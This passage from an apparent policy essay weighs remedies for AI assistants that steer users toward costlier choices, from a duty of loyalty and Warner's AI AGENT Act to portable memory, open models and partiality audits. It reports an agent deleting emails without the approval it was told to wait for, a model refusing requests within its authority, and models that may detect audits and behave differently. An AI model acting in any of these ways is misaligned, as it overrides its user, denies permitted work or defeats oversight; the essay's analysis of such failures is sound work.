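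The duty Lange describes applies to the developer's decisions, so a developer can breach it even when the assistant gives a good answer. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from. She breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest has compromised her judgment. Likewise, correcting one biased answer does not remove the developer's financial interest or its control over the next answer.

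The duty forbids a company from letting its interest in engagement shape the assistant at users' expense. Lange allows companies to train on signals that track benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are less reliable, and using them carelessly is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead it but fails to correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Training on retention or advertising revenue creates a conflict of interest from the start.

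By this standard, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 looks like a failure of competence. If OpenAI had made the safer version of ChatGPT more flattering to meet its October target for daily users, that would have been disloyal, even if no one was harmed.

A company that can eliminate a conflict must do so. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, so that it doesn't affect decisions about users, and if that fails too, it must stop the activity. Lange proposes four internal measures to neutralise conflicts:

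- One team answers for engagement, and a separate one for training, testing and other choices that affect users.
- Independent reviewers check the training and testing against users' interests.
- The company records the reasons for its decisions in a form that outsiders can examine later.
- Identifiable people are responsible for each decision.

Separating the teams may not be enough. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, but Lange concedes that an assistant's engagement measure is often closely tied to what its training optimises. He also says that loyalty is compatible with a company's commercial interest in engagement. Both claims can hold only if companies can keep that interest out of training, which he acknowledges current methods struggle to do.

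### The two flights under a duty of loyalty

In the invented example, the firm earns $75 more if its user books the $1,350 flight instead of the $600 one. It could remove this conflict by charging $60 for either booking. It would still gain from persuading her to travel, but not from choosing the more expensive flight. According to Lange, a firm that can make this change must do so.

Warner's proposal is more permissive. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says agents could potentially earn money from affiliate links, provided they don't put their own interests ahead of the user's. The firm could therefore recommend the $600 flight and keep its 10% commission, but recommending the $1,350 flight to earn an extra $75 would break the rule. The June text of the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would bar any contract or consent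 form from waiving this rule.

A duty that required only disclosure would be much weaker. Greenwood's working test of loyalty is whether a seller's payment influenced a recommendation "without disclosure", so the $1,350 flight could pass with a label. Labels did little to protect people in the book experiment. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, also accepts disclosure for many conflicts, but would let an assistant decline to advise when a conflict is serious enough. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) goes further, applying agency law to treat a platform's secret order to favour certain sellers, even more expensive ones, as a violation of loyalty.

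The penalty also has to grow with the number of people affected. At a 5% chance of being caught, the $1,500 loss needed to deter the firm from steering one user becomes $1.5 billion for a million users. Under Warner's draft, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, which makes penalties of that size conceivable.

### Whether the duty changes conduct

The best evidence comes from human advisers. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compared sales of deferred annuities, investments that pay an income later, across US states with different rules. Where advisers owed their clients a fiduciary duty, which includes loyalty, risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points higher, or about $250 a year on $100,000.

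The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. Some of the firms that stayed out may have depended on bad advice, but Bhattacharya and colleagues' model also allows for the duty deterring firms by raising their fixed costs. For assistants, such costs could favour the largest companies, which can most easily pay for lawyers, reviewers and records.

No comparable evidence exists for assistants. Greenwood gave an old, small OpenAI model a contract setting out its duties and tested it in 47 scenarios. The model passed the overall assessment in 40, but only three scenarios tested whether it would resist a conflict of interest. Its most notable failure was refusing requests within its authority.

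Another risk is that a company will overrule users for their own good. Erickson would let an assistant warn someone about vaping but still answer a question about it. Lange adds a duty of good faith, under which a developer exceeds his authority if he makes an assistant argue with its users more because he thinks this is good for them, even if he is right. He may still make changes needed to comply with the law or prevent abuse.

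### Duties to shareholders

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, made the best-known case against giving online platforms fiduciary duties to their users. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests would prevail if the two duties conflicted. A company whose profits depend on using people's data therefore could not also be loyal to those people.

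Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that Delaware law requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If a statute required Meta to put Muse's users first, its directors could not lawfully disobey it to earn more by steering users, and they could be personally liable if they knowingly did so. Financial companies already owe duties to both clients and shareholders, and Tuch finds no sign that courts or the companies regard these duties as incompatible.

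This answers the legal objection for a duty that binds the company, but it doesn't make the voluntary promises in behaviour documents any safer. It also doesn't answer Khan and Pozen's other worry, that a fiduciary label would make lawmakers complacent about the platforms' size and power. Lange accepts that point and proposes the duty as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

### Proving a breach

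Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits alone can't enforce the duty, because a user who never sees the $600 flight doesn't know she has lost $750, and few people would sue over that sum even if they knew. Goodman (2026) adds in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that an honest mistake can look like disloyalty. If the $1,350 flight leaves at a better time, the assistant may have been steering its user or may have guessed wrong about what she wanted.

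But a regulator can look for evidence inside the company. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, charged three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over an automated investment adviser. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own analyses showed that holding so much cash in clients' portfolios would lower their returns under most market conditions. Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022) reported that the subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the charges.

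The case shows that a regulator can obtain redress for a conflict of interest inside an automated adviser without working out what each client would have chosen. But the redress came more than three years after the conduct ended, and a company that never analysed the effect on its clients would have left less evidence. Under Lange's version of the duty of care, a company's ignorance of that effect would itself be a breach if it could have found out.

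Warner's draft requires agents to log their actions and show users the log on request. The log would show that an agent booked the $1,350 flight, but not necessarily that it had dropped the $600 one. Goodman warns that a model's written reasoning isn't yet a reliable account of why it acted. Investigators would therefore need Lange's records of company decisions as well as the agent's log.

Enforcement would also give the government power over assistants. The draft would make companies register their agents with the FTC, which could remove agents that breached their duties. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which makes the FTC more political. An administration might threaten to remove an assistant whose answers it disliked, though it would first have to find a breach of the listed duties.

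### Taking one's memory elsewhere

A right to move stored history to another assistant would reduce the dependence that builds up as an assistant learns about its user. The old provider would have to export the user's conversations, preferences and settings in a form that the new assistant could use. People who never leave could benefit too, since a provider has more reason to treat them well if they can leave easily.

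The closest precedent for letting users take their data to another assistant is the right to keep a phone number. Goodman notes that a 1996 US law gave landline customers this right when they changed company, and that regulators later extended it to mobile phones, which increased competition. But a phone number works the same way on every network, while one company's summary of a person's habits may be of little use to another company's model.

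EU law already gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. European data protection authorities interpret this right as excluding conclusions the company has drawn about them. A user might therefore get back every message she sent about her holidays, but not the company's inference that she rarely compares prices, which would be more useful to someone who wanted to steer her.

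Dorri and Zwick propose that users should have the same access to the shared history as the company does. The customer in their example could then quote the archived conversations when contesting a refused loan. They also favour systems that forget by design, which would leave less history to move and less to exploit. No one has yet shown that either proposal would make people more willing to switch assistants.

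Privacy is the most serious objection, because a complete export puts years of intimate information in one file that a thief or a dishonest assistant could take. Companies could reduce this risk by letting users choose what to transfer, checking their identity and deleting the original afterwards. Even a safe transfer won't help a user who doesn't know her old assistant was steering her, or whose new assistant earns the same commission.

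### Assistants on one's own machine

When a user runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the operator no longer controls its instructions, its memory or when it is updated. The sponsorship experiments suggest this would help against hidden commissions. Open-weight models nearly stopped recommending sponsored flights when users told them to ignore the sponsor's instruction, and a user running the model herself would not have to include that instruction.

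Her agent would still reflect the developer's training, including any slant, such as Qwen's toward China. Shops can still block it, and the outside services it consults can still return unlabelled advertisements.

Security is a bigger problem for most people. Genasci Smith and colleagues say OpenClaw was designed without safety guardrails. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, but it deleted them without waiting. If she could not control her agent, few ordinary users can expect to do better.

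A user could instead pay a company to maintain the assistant while she kept control of its memory and instructions. That company would need its own duty of loyalty. Lange leaves open who, if anyone, owes the duty when people run open-weight models themselves. Warner's draft addresses this oddly by counting a person who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so she would apparently have to register with the FTC before her own software could use the new access rights.

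### Publicly funded models

Public funding affects training, the earliest point of control, by giving the developer a purpose other than profit. One example is Apertus, an open model that the Swiss federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and documentation of the data, so outsiders can investigate where a bias came from.

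When Apertus launched, the telecoms company Swisscom offered it to business customers, and a project called Public AI made it available to the public. This shows that a public body can train and release a usable model, but not that many people will choose it. To turn Apertus into a personal agent, an operator also has to add memory and connections to users' accounts. If that operator takes commissions, it may steer users even though a public body trained the model.

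The main objection on quality is that Apertus was well behind the best commercial models at release, and matching them would cost far more. A public model good enough for everyday tasks could still be a useful fallback, though how much that would cost is unclear.

The political objection is harder to address, because a government that funds a model may want to influence its answers. Publishing the weights offers partial protection, since a later government can't alter copies that people have already downloaded. An independent board could also help, and the law that creates it could make some of the public's decisions binding, unlike the results of the companies' public consultations.

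### Independent audits for partiality

An audit makes some uses of control over an assistant easier to detect, though it doesn't remove anyone's control. Audits help because a user's own best defence, asking for a neutral comparison, fails if the operator has already removed an option, such as a cheaper flight.

Detecting a small bias requires a large sample. Suppose an assistant recommends the more expensive flight in 50% of conversations when no one pays for the recommendation, and in 55% when an airline does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor needs about 1,560 conversations of each kind. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 39,000 of each. No traveller could collect that many, but an auditor could with automated test accounts.

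Work by Finke and Casper and by Timoneda shows that outsiders can already run such audits. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, plans to test benchmarks for loyalty. There is no evidence yet that regular, published audits make companies correct the problems the audits reveal.

A company could pass an audit without treating users fairly, since models may detect a test and operators may give them different instructions for testers. Auditors should therefore test the consumer apps unannounced, through ordinary accounts, and have legal access to past versions of the system prompt. They should also examine whole conversations, because a recommendation that looks fair on its own can result from a biased question earlier on.

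The auditor's independence matters too. Warner's draft lets private bodies certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply. The draft excludes a certifier that earns most of its revenue from any single agent company or platform. But one that earned a third of its revenue from each of Meta, OpenAI and Google would qualify, even though the companies it judged would pay for all its work. Funding audits through a levy on the industry, with a regulator assigning the auditors, would weaken the incentive to favor those companies.

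### Which remedy addresses which problem

In the table, "evidence" means that an experiment, an audit or experience in another market is relevant to the remedy, and "argument" means that only reasoning supports the entry. A dash means little or no direct effect.

| Remedy | Hidden commission | Bias toward the maker | Exclusion of rivals | Government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Evidence from human advisers; argument for assistants | Argument | — | Argument that enforcement could increase it |
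| Portable memory | Argument, if users learn of the steering | Argument, if users learn of the bias | Evidence from phone numbers; argument for assistants | Argument, if another assistant is freer |
| Local or open-weight assistant | Evidence that removing a sponsor's instruction works | Evidence that slants from training can remain | — | Evidence that a slant toward the state can remain |
| Publicly funded model | Argument, if the operator takes no commission | Argument | Argument that newcomers gain a model to build on | Argument in both directions |
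| Partiality audits | Evidence that tests can detect steering, not that they deter it | Evidence that tests can detect it, not that they deter it | — | Evidence that tests can detect slants, but not who caused them |
| Mandated interoperability | — | — | Evidence that orders can restore access; effect on use unknown | — |
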